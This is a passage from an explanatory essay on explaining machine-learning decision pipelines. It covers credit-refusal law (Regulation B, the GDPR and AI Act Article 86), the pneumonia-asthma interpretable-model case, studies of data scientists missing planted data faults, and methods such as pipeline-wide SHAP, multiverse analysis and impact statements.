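A lender may refuse an application as incomplete if blank fields leave it without enough information to decide. But if it has enough information and makes a decision, the commentary forbids it to give the missing information as the reason. This seems to cover the earlier loan applicant whose empty missed-payments field the software filled with a 1. The lender made a decision, so it couldn't give the blank as the reason for refusal, although a 0 in that field would have led to a loan. It could write "missed payments", since it scored that factor.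 It is doubtful that those words accurately describe a number that came from other people's files, and the commentary doesn't discuss filled-in values. The lender could reduce the confusion by naming the factor and adding that it had estimated the value.

The duty to give accurate reasons rests on the Act, Regulation B and the official commentary, so the Bureau's withdrawal of 67 guidance documents in May 2025 didn't remove it. In August 2026 those three sources still contained all the provisions described here. None of the three requires a lender to explain choices made in building a model, such as predicting default instead of profit.

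### The GDPR and the case of the ten-euro contract

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions that significantly affect them. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her credit standing insufficient. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case, adds that her credit score was good. If so, even a full explanation of the score would not have shown why she failed the check.

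According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court ruled that the company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used in the decision and how. It may be appropriate to tell them how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because that isn't a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation.

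The ruling is about the procedure behind the decision, including any data preparation or policy rule that affected the result. A points score is an algorithm that fits on a page, and if a refusal really did follow from the applicant's recorded data and a fixed cut-off, the table with a short account of how it applied to them might come close to satisfying the ruling. But the loan applicant with the blank field would need to know that the 1 for missed payments wasn't their own data. Telling people how different data would have changed the result could also amount to running the earlier test on the raw record.

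Trade secrets don't automatically override the right. According to the CJEU press release, a company that considers the information secret must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person can see. National law can't set a general rule denying access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. A lender's vendor might therefore have to show an authority or a court how it arrived at a risk index of 640, even if the applicant never sees the details.

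The right may not apply when a person takes part in the decision, since the GDPR's restrictions cover only decisions based solely on automated processing. But in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21), the Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The decision could still fall outside the rule if a loan officer seriously reviews each file.

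### Article 86 of the AI Act

The right to explanation in the EU's AI Act explicitly covers more than the model. Under the article's text, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the organization that made the decision must explain the AI system's role in it and the decision's "main elements". The right applies to decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

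An account of the model alone wouldn't satisfy this. The credit union would have to tell the applicant at 55% that the prediction sent the application to a loan officer, and give the main elements of the officer's decision. A program with 100 places would presumably have to mention the quota, if the article covered the program. But an organization might describe the system's role with little detail about the model, because the article doesn't define "main elements". The European consumer organization BEUC wants the EU to settle such questions. Its *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) recommends guidelines to ensure that explanations are meaningful, that people can act on them, and that they are linked to enforcement and redress.

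Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so the GDPR comes first for fully automated decisions. Article 86 matters most when a person decides with the help of a score. But the Act's recital 171, quoted on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86* page, refers to decisions "based mainly upon the output" of the system. If a decision-maker barely used the score, as the Dane County judge may have done, the person affected might have no right to an explanation under Article 86.

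It is also unclear whether anyone can use the right yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July. For systems listed in Annex III, it postponed the main rules on high-risk systems, in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It didn't amend the GDPR. It also didn't amend Article 86, which is in a different chapter, as Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)* page shows, so Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed, so a bank could argue that it has no high-risk systems to explain until December 2027.

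Under the amended transitional rules, the Act applies to high-risk systems that were on the market before the postponed rules take effect only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this would exempt a bank from Article 86 for a credit model it introduced in 2025 and never redesigned. Systems intended for use by public authorities have no such permanent exemption and must comply by 2 August 2030.

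## Whether reading the model reveals faults in the pipeline

Advocates of interpretable models have a good answer to much of this. A fault in the training data often changes the model, so an expert who can read the model may notice something odd, trace it to its source and fix it. The same fault would probably stay hidden in a black box. The best-known evidence comes from research on pneumonia.

### Asthma and pneumonia

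*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project from the mid-1990s that compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could use the predictions to admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. On one dataset, a neural network had an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression had 0.77, but the researchers chose logistic regression for use with patients.

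They did so because of a third method, which was less accurate than the network but produced readable rules. According to one of its rules, patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. But a hospital that relied on this rule to decide whom to admit would have sent asthma patients home, without the care that had kept their risk low.

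The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same asthma pattern. They could have corrected that, for example by retraining it without the asthma feature, but they rejected the network because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. Perhaps pregnant women also received extra care, and the network rated them as low-risk too. Logistic regression had the asthma problem as well, but anyone could see the negative weight and change it.

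Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a GAM with ten pairwise interaction terms on 9,847 patients from the project and tested it on 4,352 others. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, so the readable model was no less accurate. Its plots again showed a reduced risk for asthma, and also for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers in the 1990s had missed the pattern for chest pain. A readable model can reveal only patterns that it has learned, and according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk by Caruana, the old rule-based system had no rule about chest pain.

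The asthma plot shows only a score below zero. A reader had to know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous to recognize the score as a problem. To understand why it happened, they also had to know how hospitals treat asthma patients, because none of the model's 46 features records treatment.

The reader also has to know what the model is for. The slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) call the original model correct for actuarial use. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the usual care, and asthma patients really are low-risk under that care. The same score is dangerous when a hospital uses it to decide who gets the care. The fault is a mismatch between the model $f$ and the decision rule $d$, so someone who read only $f$ couldn't tell whether there was one.

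### What the expert can and can't correct

Caruana and colleagues suggest deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Editing the term is safer than removing the feature and retraining, because retraining could shift part of the effect to correlated features such as wheezing.

Neither repair gives the right number. Suppose a patient's risk of death would be 10% without asthma, and the model gives asthma a score of −0.5 on the log-odds scale, which lowers the predicted risk to 6%. Deleting the term brings the prediction back to 10%. But if asthma without intensive care really adds 1.0 to the log-odds, the true risk for a patient sent home is 23%. This effect can't be estimated from the data, because most of the asthma patients in them received the extra care. Caruana (2017) points out in slides for another talk that collecting the correct data would be unethical.

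The researchers were also lucky to notice the problem, which they did because treatment had more than canceled out the danger of asthma. In the table, asthma without special care always adds 1.0, and only the benefit of that care, which is an invented figure, varies.

| Effect of the extra care | Asthma's score in the model | Doctor's likely reaction |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | −0.5 | Alarm |
| −1.0 | 0 | Perhaps surprise |
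| −0.5 | +0.5 | None |

In the last row, the model predicts a risk of 15% for the patient whose risk at home is 23%. That is a serious error, but the score has the sign a doctor expects, so nobody has a reason to investigate.

### Finding imputed values in a curve

Filling in missing values can leave a trace that takes less medical knowledge to find. In the intensive-care data, replacing missing P/F ratios with the average produced a deep dip in the risk curve at that value. Chen and colleagues built a program to look for such marks. Filling blanks with the average doesn't change the average, so the program knows where to look. It then checks whether the curve bends unusually sharply there. If the curve has the heights $f_{k-1}$, $f_k$ and $f_{k+1}$ in three neighboring bins of equal width, the bend is proportional to

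$$f_{k-1} - 2f_k + f_{k+1}$$

A steady slope such as 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 has a bend of 0, while a dip such as 0.4, −0.2, 0.2 has a bend of 1. The program compares the bends in all the model's curves and flags roughly the most extreme 5%. An imputation counts as potentially harmful if the bin containing the average is flagged.

The program flagged 4 of 13 continuous features, including heart rate, where the spike was so small that Chen and colleagues hadn't noticed it by eye. A flag suggests a possible problem but doesn't prove one, since some bins will always be in the most extreme 5%, and the study didn't confirm that all four imputations did harm.

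The method works only for missing values filled in with the mean or median, because MissForest's estimates leave no single spike to look for. Chen and colleagues found the damage from MissForest by comparing curves fitted after different kinds of imputation, and by knowing that doctors had skipped the test for healthy patients. Someone who saw only the finished model could not have made that comparison or known why the values were missing.

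A fault that is visible in the model may still be impossible to repair there. In the pneumonia data, hospitals left normal heart rates blank, and the blanks became zeros. An expert can correct for this by giving heart rates from 38 to 125, where there is no data, the same score as zero, but no such edit can fix the dip in the P/F curve.

The fitting algorithm also affects whether the dip is visible. Chang and colleagues found the drop in the P/F curve with the EBM and FLAM, but a spline can't bend that sharply. The spline's curve was instead distorted between about 300 and 600, where it underestimated the risk for everyone. Its AUC was 82.8% and the EBM's was 83.4%, so comparing their accuracy would have done little to reveal the problem. A reader might well prefer the smoother curve, even though its error affected more patients.

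Readers can also mistake an effect of the algorithm for a fault in the data. Tree-based GAMs can produce jumps where the true relationship is smooth, as described earlier. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) shows that spline-based models can also bend in regions without any data. An odd shape is still a reason to check the data, even though the algorithm may have caused it.

### Data scientists and planted faults

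The pneumonia researchers had medical advice and plenty of time. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) tested how well data scientists do in conditions closer to ordinary work. Caruana was on the team, and the study used a GAM from InterpretML, a software package that several team members had helped to develop, so they had no obvious interest in an unflattering result.

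The researchers first interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work. They then built those problems into a task with US census data from 1994, in which a model predicts who earns more than $50,000. Eleven data scientists at a large technology company took part. Six used the GAM, and five used SHAP plots of a more complex model. All received a tutorial and could explore the data and the model freely before answering questions.

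| Problem | How it appeared in the task | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values filled with the average | Age set to 38 for 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" listed separately | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Education included twice, in different forms | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary bands | Weekly hours cut at 30, 60 and 90 | 3 of 11 |
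| Outdated data | Question about whether the model would work today | 10 of 11 |
| Too few examples | Request to improve the model using 20 of its errors | 8 of 11 |

Participants found an average of 2.5 of the six problems, but the two they found most often didn't require them to spot anything in a plot. The other four tested their reading of the model, and participants found these in 11 of 44 attempts, or 25%. Even that rate is generous, because the questions named the affected feature and any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as finding the problem.

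The fault in the age data was large. As a rough illustration, suppose that 240 of 1,000 people are high earners, including 8 of the 25 people aged 38. Wrongly recording 24 other high earners as 38 raises the share of high earners at that age from 32% to 65%. One participant who used the GAM saw the resulting spike and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another, using SHAP, ran a statistical test on the data, got the same pattern and concluded that all was good, but the test used the same faulty ages, so it could only reproduce the pattern. On average, participants rated their confidence that the explanations were reasonable at 5 out of 7.

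Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists using the same data and models. They showed about half of them plots with the feature names rearranged so that the least important appeared as the most important. People who saw these plots were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were no less willing to deploy it and no more likely to mention a suspicion. Across all groups, about two-thirds rated the model highly for deployment.

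Participants who used the GAM read the plots more accurately and with less effort than those who used SHAP, and lost more confidence in the model when the plots were manipulated. But they still rarely voiced suspicions. Only 1.9% of all participants could accurately describe the vertical axis of the single-feature curves (or SHAP's equivalent), and nearly half didn't understand it at all.

Data scientists are often the people who check a model before anyone uses it, and they need no special expertise to doubt that incomes jump at exactly 38. A defender of interpretable models could still object that these eleven were the wrong readers, because most barely knew the dataset and none had to live with the consequences of a bad model. Experience did help, since people who had used machine learning for longer gave lower deployment ratings.

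If readers usually catch anywhere near 25% of faults, finding none is weak evidence that there are none. Suppose half of all models have a fault of this kind, and a reader catches a quarter of the faults and never raises a false alarm. When the reader finds nothing, the chance of a fault falls only from 50% to 43%.

The 25% comes from eleven people, and it isn't clear whether anyone has replicated the study. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025), a newer user experiment with GAMs, scored the insights people drew from the curves but did not test whether they found faults. Adapting the GAM to each user made no significant difference to how specific or complex those insights were.

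Software may be better at finding faults but more prone to reporting too many. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model checked clinical models by changing their inputs and observing the predictions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, and a simple audit script found it in all 24 models. The planted flaws were conspicuous, such as an effect in the wrong direction or an implausible step. But the language model also reported an average of 17.3 problems per run for models without a planted flaw, and 60% of the reports that could be checked failed the check. The check was strict, because it tested average behavior, while most reports described a single cut point or type of patient. EBMs drew 22.5 reports per run and logistic regressions 1.5. An EBM's curves consist of many small steps, which a suspicious reader can report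 as problems.

### When a fault contradicts intuition

Selbst and Barocas offer a reason why inspection worked so well in the asthma case. The feature had a plain meaning, and doctors knew enough about it to tell a story about how the pattern arose. Selbst and Barocas argue that such cases are not typical. If the model had associated skin cancer with a lower risk of death from pneumonia, even an expert wouldn't have known what to make of it. No obvious story explains that pattern, but it would be wrong to dismiss it as a flaw in the data.

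The pneumonia model contains patterns whose causes are uncertain. Caruana and colleagues only suspect that patients with chest pain or lung disease also received earlier and more aggressive care, and they recommend further investigation. The age curve has small jumps at 67 and 86. The researchers suggest the first may reflect retirement and changes in health insurance, and the second may come from doctors treating the very old differently or from the algorithm. These guesses are sensible, but the curve would look the same whichever was right.

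Selbst and Barocas also warn that intuition can supply a convincing story for a false pattern, as happened in the survey by Kaur and colleagues. Unlike most participants, one with only two months' experience of machine learning worried about the spike in the late thirties. But this person attributed it to a boom that had benefited one group of people, and objected that those people would grow older. The worry was justified, but the explanation missed that the group consisted partly of people whose real ages had been overwritten.

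Most readers can miss a fault even when it contradicts intuition. Only four of the eleven participants noticed the age spike. Duplicate categories, redundant features and arbitrary bands look unremarkable in a plot, and one to three participants noticed each of them. With so few participants, that difference is small, so the study gives little evidence on whether faults that don't contradict intuition are harder to find.

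The argument from intuition also applies more to people than to programs. Chen and colleagues' detector looks for the effect that filling in missing values with an average has on a curve, so it doesn't need expectations about heart rates. This is better than intuition for faults with a recognizable shape, but most pipeline faults don't have one.

### Which faults leave a trace

Reading the model can reveal a fault only if the fault changed the model. It cannot reveal faults that arise only when people use the model, such as the miscalculated inputs in Allegheny County. A fault that does change $f$ is visible only if it produces a shape or a sign that the reader has reason to doubt.

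| Fault | Trace in the model | What it takes to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Blanks filled with the average | Dip or spike at one value, if the curve can bend sharply | A detector or an attentive reader |
| Normal values never recorded | Stretch of curve without data | A plot of how many records lie at each value |
| Treatment that reverses a risk | Effect with the wrong sign | Medical knowledge and the intended use |
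| Treatment that offsets part of a risk | Effect too small, with the right sign | Evidence from outside the model |
| Blanks filled by prediction | Altered curves without an obvious mark | Models rebuilt with other imputations |
| Cost used in place of need | Plausible weights for the wrong outcome | The name of the target and data on health |
| Wrong inputs, cut-offs, quotas or overrides at decision time | None | Records of the actual decisions |

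Only the first three rows support the claim that experts can find faults by reading the model, and finding the faults in the second and third also requires information that isn't in the model. The faults in the next three rows change the model into another believable one. A developer could see the difference by comparing it with a model built from better data, but a reader who has only one model can't make that comparison.

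## Methods for explaining the whole pipeline

Someone who can run or rebuild the pipeline can learn much more than someone who has only the finished model. They can change a raw record and see whether the decision changes, leave out a preparation step, or try options the developer rejected. Researchers have turned each of these ideas into a method, but most of the methods have had little testing.

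### Treating the pipeline as one function

The most direct method is to explain $g$ instead of $f$. An analyst writes one program that takes a raw record, prepares it, runs the model, applies the decision rule and returns the decision.

If the pipeline is small, the analyst can then write out what it does in terms of the record. The lender in the loan example gives 2 points for debt above 35% of income and 1 for each missed payment, counts an empty field as one missed payment, and refuses at 3 points. It therefore refuses two groups of people:

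- anyone with three or more missed payments
- anyone whose debt is above 35% of income and who has either a missed payment or an empty missed-payments field

This list is as easy to read as the points score and is true for every applicant. The applicant with the blank field could use it to see what went wrong. But the list is short only because the lender fills every blank with the same number. If the lender used random forests to estimate missing values from twenty other entries, nobody could write such a list, and the analyst would need a post-hoc method.

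SHAP is one option. Suppose the analyst compares the applicant with someone who has the same income, a debt of 6,000 and a recorded 0 for missed payments. The two records differ in two entries, so there are four combinations to run through the pipeline.

| Debt | Missed-payments field | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 0 | 0 | Loan |
| 12,000 | 0 | 2 | Loan |
| 6,000 | Empty | 1 | Loan |
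| 12,000 | Empty | 3 | Refusal |

Neither change alone leads to a refusal, but together they do, so SHAP attributes half of the refusal to the debt and half to the empty field. For the other applicant, who had the same debt and a recorded missed payment, SHAP would attribute the second half to the missed payment. SHAP values computed from the model's features couldn't distinguish these two people.

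However, the split depends on whose record is used for comparison. If the other person's field had also been empty, the two records would have differed only in debt, and SHAP would have attributed the whole refusal to debt.

Standard software supports part of this method. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) combines preparation steps such as one-hot encoding and scaling with the model in a single object. The SHAP values then refer to the original features, and a categorical feature gets one value instead of one for each encoded column. This covers $p$ and $f$ but not the decision rule, and it covers only the steps inside the object. If a clerk or another program filled in missing values beforehand, the analyst would still be explaining the filled-in values.

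The main drawback is the number of runs required. An exact SHAP calculation for 20 raw inputs involves more than a million combinations, so software usually samples them. The analyst must also be able to run every step repeatedly, so the method can't cover a loan officer's judgement. If the pipeline applies a quota, the result depends on whether the analyst holds the other applicants' records fixed.

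SHAP values for the whole pipeline also lack much of what makes a points score readable. Sokol and Flach describe two kinds of transparency that the computer scientist Zachary Lipton distinguished. A model is decomposable if people can understand its inputs, weights and calculations separately, and simulatable if they can work through the whole calculation themselves. A points score has both properties, which the SHAP result above lacks. The applicant learns that debt accounts for half of the refusal, but not that the threshold was 35% or what would happen to somebody else. A lender could avoid this loss by giving applicants the points table along with the result for the raw record.

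### Passing an explanation back through the steps

*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) describes a method that explains the pipeline one stage at a time, starting with the last. The analyst divides each input's share among the inputs of the previous stage, and continues back to the raw record.

For example, the earlier score gives 5 points for a vendor's risk index above 600 and 1 point for a missed payment. Suppose an applicant has a missed payment, a new account and an index of 640, while a comparison person with neither has an index of 560. The vendor attributes 60 points of the 80-point difference in the index to the missed payment and 20 to the new account. The lender divides the score's 5 points in the same proportion, giving 3.75 to the missed payment and 1.25 to the new account. The missed payment also adds 1 point directly, so it accounts for 4.75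 of the applicant's 6 points.

The applicant can now see that the index contributed 5 points and what produced them. The vendor can keep its model secret because it only has to reveal how it divided the difference.

But the result is approximate. If the vendor's model adds the two effects, the missed payment alone would have raised the index to 620, which is enough for the 5 points, and the new account alone would have raised it only to 580. So the new account made no difference to the score, although the method gives it 1.25 points. SHAP values for both stages together would give all 6 points to the missed payment. Any cut-off between stages can cause this kind of error.

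Pyreal, Zytek and colleagues' system for restating explanations in terms of more readable features, starts from a finished explanation of the model. It assigns a binned number the contribution of its bin. It adds up the contributions of one-hot columns, which is the common mistake described earlier. When a preparation step has merged several features into one, it may be impossible to divide the contribution among them, and Pyreal then stops converting or skips that step.

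The converted explanation can also repeat the original problem. In a sample program by Zytek and colleagues, the step that fills in missing values is set to apply to the data shown to users as well, so the loan applicant would presumably still see one missed payment.

Zytek and colleagues asked 94 people to rate the usefulness of converted and unconverted explanations from 1 to 5. People with little experience of data and none of real estate gave the converted explanations an average of 3.06 and the unconverted ones 2.40. People with more data experience preferred the unconverted ones, by 3.01 to 2.73. Participants questioned the model's logic in seven comments on the converted explanations and one on the unconverted ones, which suggests that readable features help people find fault with a model. The study didn't test whether participants could identify what had determined a prediction.

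### Measuring the effect of a preparation step

None of these methods shows how a preparation step affected what the model learned. *Towards Extending XAI for Full Data Science Pipelines* (Geisler and Binnig, 2024) measures this by training models with and without the step and comparing the explanations of one prediction.

One approach uses LIME, a post-hoc method that fits a simple linear model to the predictions for slightly altered copies of a case. It gives each feature a weight between −1 and 1. In an invented example, the pipeline removes outliers and then scales the features.

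| Steps in the pipeline | Weight of missed payments | Weight of debt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Outlier removal only | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Scaling only | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Outlier removal, then scaling | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two steps together change the weights from (0.1, 0.2) to (0.5, 0.5). The difference, $v = (0.4, 0.3)$, is the pipeline vector. Geisler and Binnig then measure each step in two ways.

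The leave-out impact compares the full pipeline with one that lacks only the step in question. For outlier removal, the difference is $u = (0.5, 0.5) - (0.3, 0.6) = (0.2, -0.1)$. To express this as a single number, they project it onto the pipeline vector, which means they keep only the part that points in the same direction, and divide by that vector's length:

$$\text{impact} = \frac{u \cdot v}{v \cdot v} = \frac{0.2 \times 0.4 - 0.1 \times 0.3}{0.4^2 + 0.3^2} = \frac{0.05}{0.25} = 20\%$$

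The immediate impact compares the pipeline just before the step with the pipeline just after it, and excludes all later steps. For outlier removal, the difference is (0.3, −0.1) and the impact is 36%. The two measures differ for this step because scaling changes its effect. Scaling comes last, so its impact is 64% by both measures. The immediate impacts always add up to 100%, but the leave-out impacts need not. A negative impact means a step works against the overall effect of the pipeline.

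The single number can be small even when the change is large. A step that changed the weights by (0.3, −0.4) would have an impact of 0%, because the change is at right angles to the pipeline vector, even though it is just as long. Users should therefore also look at the length and angle of the change, which the method provides.

Geisler and Binnig tried the method on three datasets, which covered census incomes, sensor readings from metro trains, and phishing websites. They combined each with four types of model: neural networks, decision trees, support vector machines and gradient-boosted trees. The basic pipeline had five steps, and they explained at least ten cases in each setting. The results were mostly what one would expect:

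- Filling in missing values had an impact of 0 on the two datasets without any.
- Scaling mattered much less for the tree-based models, which only compare values with thresholds.
- When they removed the step with the largest impact, performance fell by between 10 and 40 percentage points.

These checks are reassuring, but they can't show how accurate the measure is because nobody knows the correct impact of a step on real data. Geisler and Binnig call the results preliminary and haven't yet tested whether data scientists can use them.

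The method requires a moderate amount of computation. A pipeline with five steps requires ten trained models. On an ordinary computer, a full run took up to 3 seconds for the tree-based models and 1 to 5 minutes for the others.

Geisler and Binnig's prototype handles only numerical data and steps that can be removed without changing the number of features. This excludes one-hot encoding, and also imputation when the model can't accept missing values. Geisler and Binnig suggest comparing a step that can't be removed with a simple version of it, but they haven't built this. The results also depend on LIME. For a GAM, a developer could remove this source of error by replacing LIME with the contributions given directly by the model's curves.

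Leaving a step out often isn't a realistic alternative either. Developers of a rule list for predicting arrests have to count prior offenses somehow, so the relevant comparison is between counting charges and counting convictions. *Instrumentation and Analysis of Native ML Pipelines via Logical Query Plans* (2024) describes a library for such comparisons, mlwhatif, which automatically rewrites a pipeline to clean, filter or encode the data differently, then runs the new version. The library reports changes in accuracy or fairness, but developers could also compare the explanations of the two versions.

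Another method, described in *Data Debugging with Shapley Importance over End-to-End Machine Learning Pipelines* (2022), calculates how much each raw training record matters to the result by tracking which prepared rows depend on it. The method is fast for certain kinds of pipeline, but it assumes that no step combines many records into one value. The lender's 1 for missed payments is a median of many training records, so the method would not strictly apply to it.

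### Steps that fail when the data change

A preparation step can also work well during development and badly later. Hasan and Pradhan (2025), in *Explanations for Machine Learning Pipelines under Data Drift*, give each step a vulnerability score. They take the original data and an altered copy, apply the step to both, and calculate

$$VS = \lambda_1 S + \lambda_2 D$$

where $S$ is the average absolute difference between the two results, $D$ measures how much the distributions of the processed data differ, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are weights that the user chooses.

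They tested this with logistic regression on census incomes and German credit data. Filling in missing values with the average had a score of 7.93 when they deleted 10% of the values in the income data, and 46.92 when they deleted 50%. Scaling scored only 0.14 and 0.77. They also trained a regression to predict the loss of accuracy from the score, so that they could warn users in advance. In one example, a score of 6.2, above a threshold of 4.9, meant that performance would probably drop by about 4%.

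Such a warning could help the lender if applicants started to leave more fields blank. But the scores don't support precise comparisons between steps. The difference $S$ depends on the units of the data after each step, and scaling usually makes the numbers smaller, which may partly explain why scaling has low scores. Hasan and Pradhan attribute those low scores to its later position in the pipeline. They also chose the weights arbitrarily, and they acknowledge that there is no true vulnerability to check the scores against. The score concerns accuracy, so it wouldn't reveal a change in the reasons for the predictions if the predictions remained good.

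### Running every defensible pipeline

Multiverse analysis tests many build-time choices at once. Analysts list the reasonable options for each choice, run every combination, and report the whole range of results. According to *One Model Many Scores* (2023), the method comes from the social sciences and originally covered data preparation, such as which records to include and how to bin values. *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (2022) brought it to machine learning, and *One Model Many Scores* adapted it to measures of fairness.

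There is good reason to expect different analysts to get different results from the same data. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues, 2026) cites a project in which independent analysts reanalyzed the original data from 100 published social science studies, at least five times per study. Of the new analyses, 34% closely matched the original result, and 26% found no effect or an opposite effect.

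Suppose the lender can handle empty fields in three ways (the training median, a zero or a flag), train on older or recent customers, and choose from four penalties on large weights, which makes $3 \times 2 \times 4 = 24$ pipelines. If the median number of missed payments is 1 among older customers and 0 among recent ones, the applicant with the blank field gets "one missed payment" as a reason in only the 4 pipelines that combine the median with older customers. An applicant with a recorded missed payment might get that reason in all 24. Reporting these counts would show the difference between the two applicants, which is not visible in the points score.

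To find out which choice is responsible, Rewolinski and colleagues compare pipelines that differ in only one choice. If $i$ is the choice, $j$ is one of its options, $b$ is a combination of all the other choices, and $r(j, b)$ is the result, the importance of the choice is

$$\text{importance}(i) = \Lambda_b\Bigl(\Phi\bigl(\{r(j, b)\}_j\bigr)\Bigr)$$

Here $\Phi$ measures the spread of the results when only this choice varies, and $\Lambda$ summarizes those spreads over all combinations of the other choices. The result can be a model's accuracy, a coefficient or anything else analysts can calculate.

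In the lender's case, let the result be 1 if the applicant's reasons include a missed payment and 0 if not, let $\Phi$ be the range, and let $\Lambda$ be the mean. The treatment of blanks matters in 4 of the 8 combinations of the other choices, so its importance is 0.5. The training period matters only in the 4 of 12 combinations that use the median, so its importance is 0.33. The penalty never matters, so its importance is 0. If $\Lambda$ were the maximum instead, the first two choices would both have an importance of 1. The maximum is useful for identifying choices that are usually harmless but occasionally make a large difference.

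Analysts have often fitted a model to the results of a multiverse and used it to judge the importance of each choice. Rewolinski and colleagues show why this can fail, using an artificial multiverse with three choices of two options each. Switching either of the first two choices always changed accuracy by 5 percentage points, but the direction depended on which option was selected for the other. Switching the third always changed accuracy by 4 points. A linear regression gave the first two choices an importance of zero because their effects canceled out on average. Several measures based on random forests also wrongly ranked the third choice first.

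Rudin's objection to surrogate models applies even more strongly here. The analysts have already run every pipeline, so they don't need a model that imitates the results. In a real multiverse analysis of whether people take hurricanes with feminine names less seriously, a linear regression accounted for only about half of the variation in results.

The main drawback is computing time, because the number of pipelines multiplies with every choice. Ten choices with three options each produce 59,049 pipelines. Some combinations also make no sense. For instance, the position of a bin's edge doesn't matter if the developer leaves age in years. Rewolinski and colleagues therefore calculate the importance of such a choice only from the pipelines in which it applies.

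### Explanation histograms and the list of options

Sharma and colleagues, whose AutoML experiments showed how much SHAP explanations vary between accurate models, propose a similar check for reviewers. A reviewer with access to the raw data runs an automated search over many plausible pipelines and calculates the same measure for each, such as the importance of height in predicting heart disease. The reviewer then plots the results in a histogram and marks the developer's reported value. If that value lies far out in a tail, the developer may have searched for a convenient explanation.

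This is only a proposal, and an unusual value doesn't prove bad intent. If a reviewer checks 20 features of an honestly built model and treats the most extreme 5% of each histogram as suspicious, about one feature will look suspicious by chance. A value in the middle doesn't prove that an explanation is right either, because if every pipeline learns from the same biased records, the bias shifts the whole histogram.

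Sharma and colleagues also suggest comparing a developer's code with the published description of the pipeline, or with normal practice in the field. Software can represent each as a diagram of steps and count the changes needed to turn one diagram into the other. Extracting those steps correctly from code or text is still difficult.

All these checks, like the earlier test that rebuilds the pipeline, depend on which pipelines count as defensible. Sharma and colleagues mention two grounds for defending a choice: it predicts better than a baseline, or experts in the field regard it as standard practice. They use the first in their experiments because it is easier to measure. Neither ground is enough. For example, replacing missing lung measurements with the average is common practice and hardly affected accuracy, but it hid the danger to some patients.

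Whoever writes the list can also influence the answer. Suppose a developer reports a value lower than those from 19 other pipelines. If the developer can add 80 minor variations of their own pipeline, the reported value will be typical of the 100. Rewolinski and colleagues allow for weighting the options by plausibility, which reduces this problem, but somebody still has to set the weights. The same paper cites recent work suggesting that a small set of well-justified options is often more informative than a huge multiverse.

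It would be better if people who know the subject agreed on the list before anyone saw the results. For a lender or a court, those people should include someone who doesn't benefit from a particular answer.

### Documenting choices and rejected alternatives

Developers can provide some of this information without rebuilding anything, by recording what they decided and why. Selbst and Barocas want these records to cover the developers' goals and constraints, the choices they made while building the model, and how the organization uses the output.

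They recommend an impact statement modeled on those that US law requires for projects that affect the environment. Developers would describe their choices, the options they rejected, their reasons, and the likely effects of each option, including not building the system. For the lender, part of the statement might look like this.

| Choice | Rejected option | Reason | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
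| Count an empty field as one missed payment | Ask the applicant | Saves staff time | Some people without missed payments are refused |
| Predict default | Predict profit | Simpler to measure | Some profitable applicants are refused |
| Refuse automatically at 3 points | Let a loan officer review the application | Faster decisions | Nobody notices unusual cases |

The first row contains what the applicant with the blank field needed to know. But the statement can't show which applicants a choice affected, so the lender would still have to check individual records.

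In the original US model, the public can read and comment on a draft. Companies may not want to reveal their strategy, so Selbst and Barocas also consider private documents that a regulator or court can demand. The GDPR's data protection impact assessments already work roughly this way. They are private, but the company must consult the data protection authority if an assessment indicates a high risk.

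Selbst and Barocas illustrate the benefit of documentation with an imaginary lawsuit over a credit score that uses social media data and disadvantages Black applicants. If the court asks only why such data should predict default, the engineer has no better answer than that it does. With good records, the engineer might be able to show that the team tested the model without that data and found a larger racial gap. That wouldn't automatically justify the model, but it would give the court something relevant to assess. Selbst and Barocas accept that some models will remain hard to judge even with full documentation.

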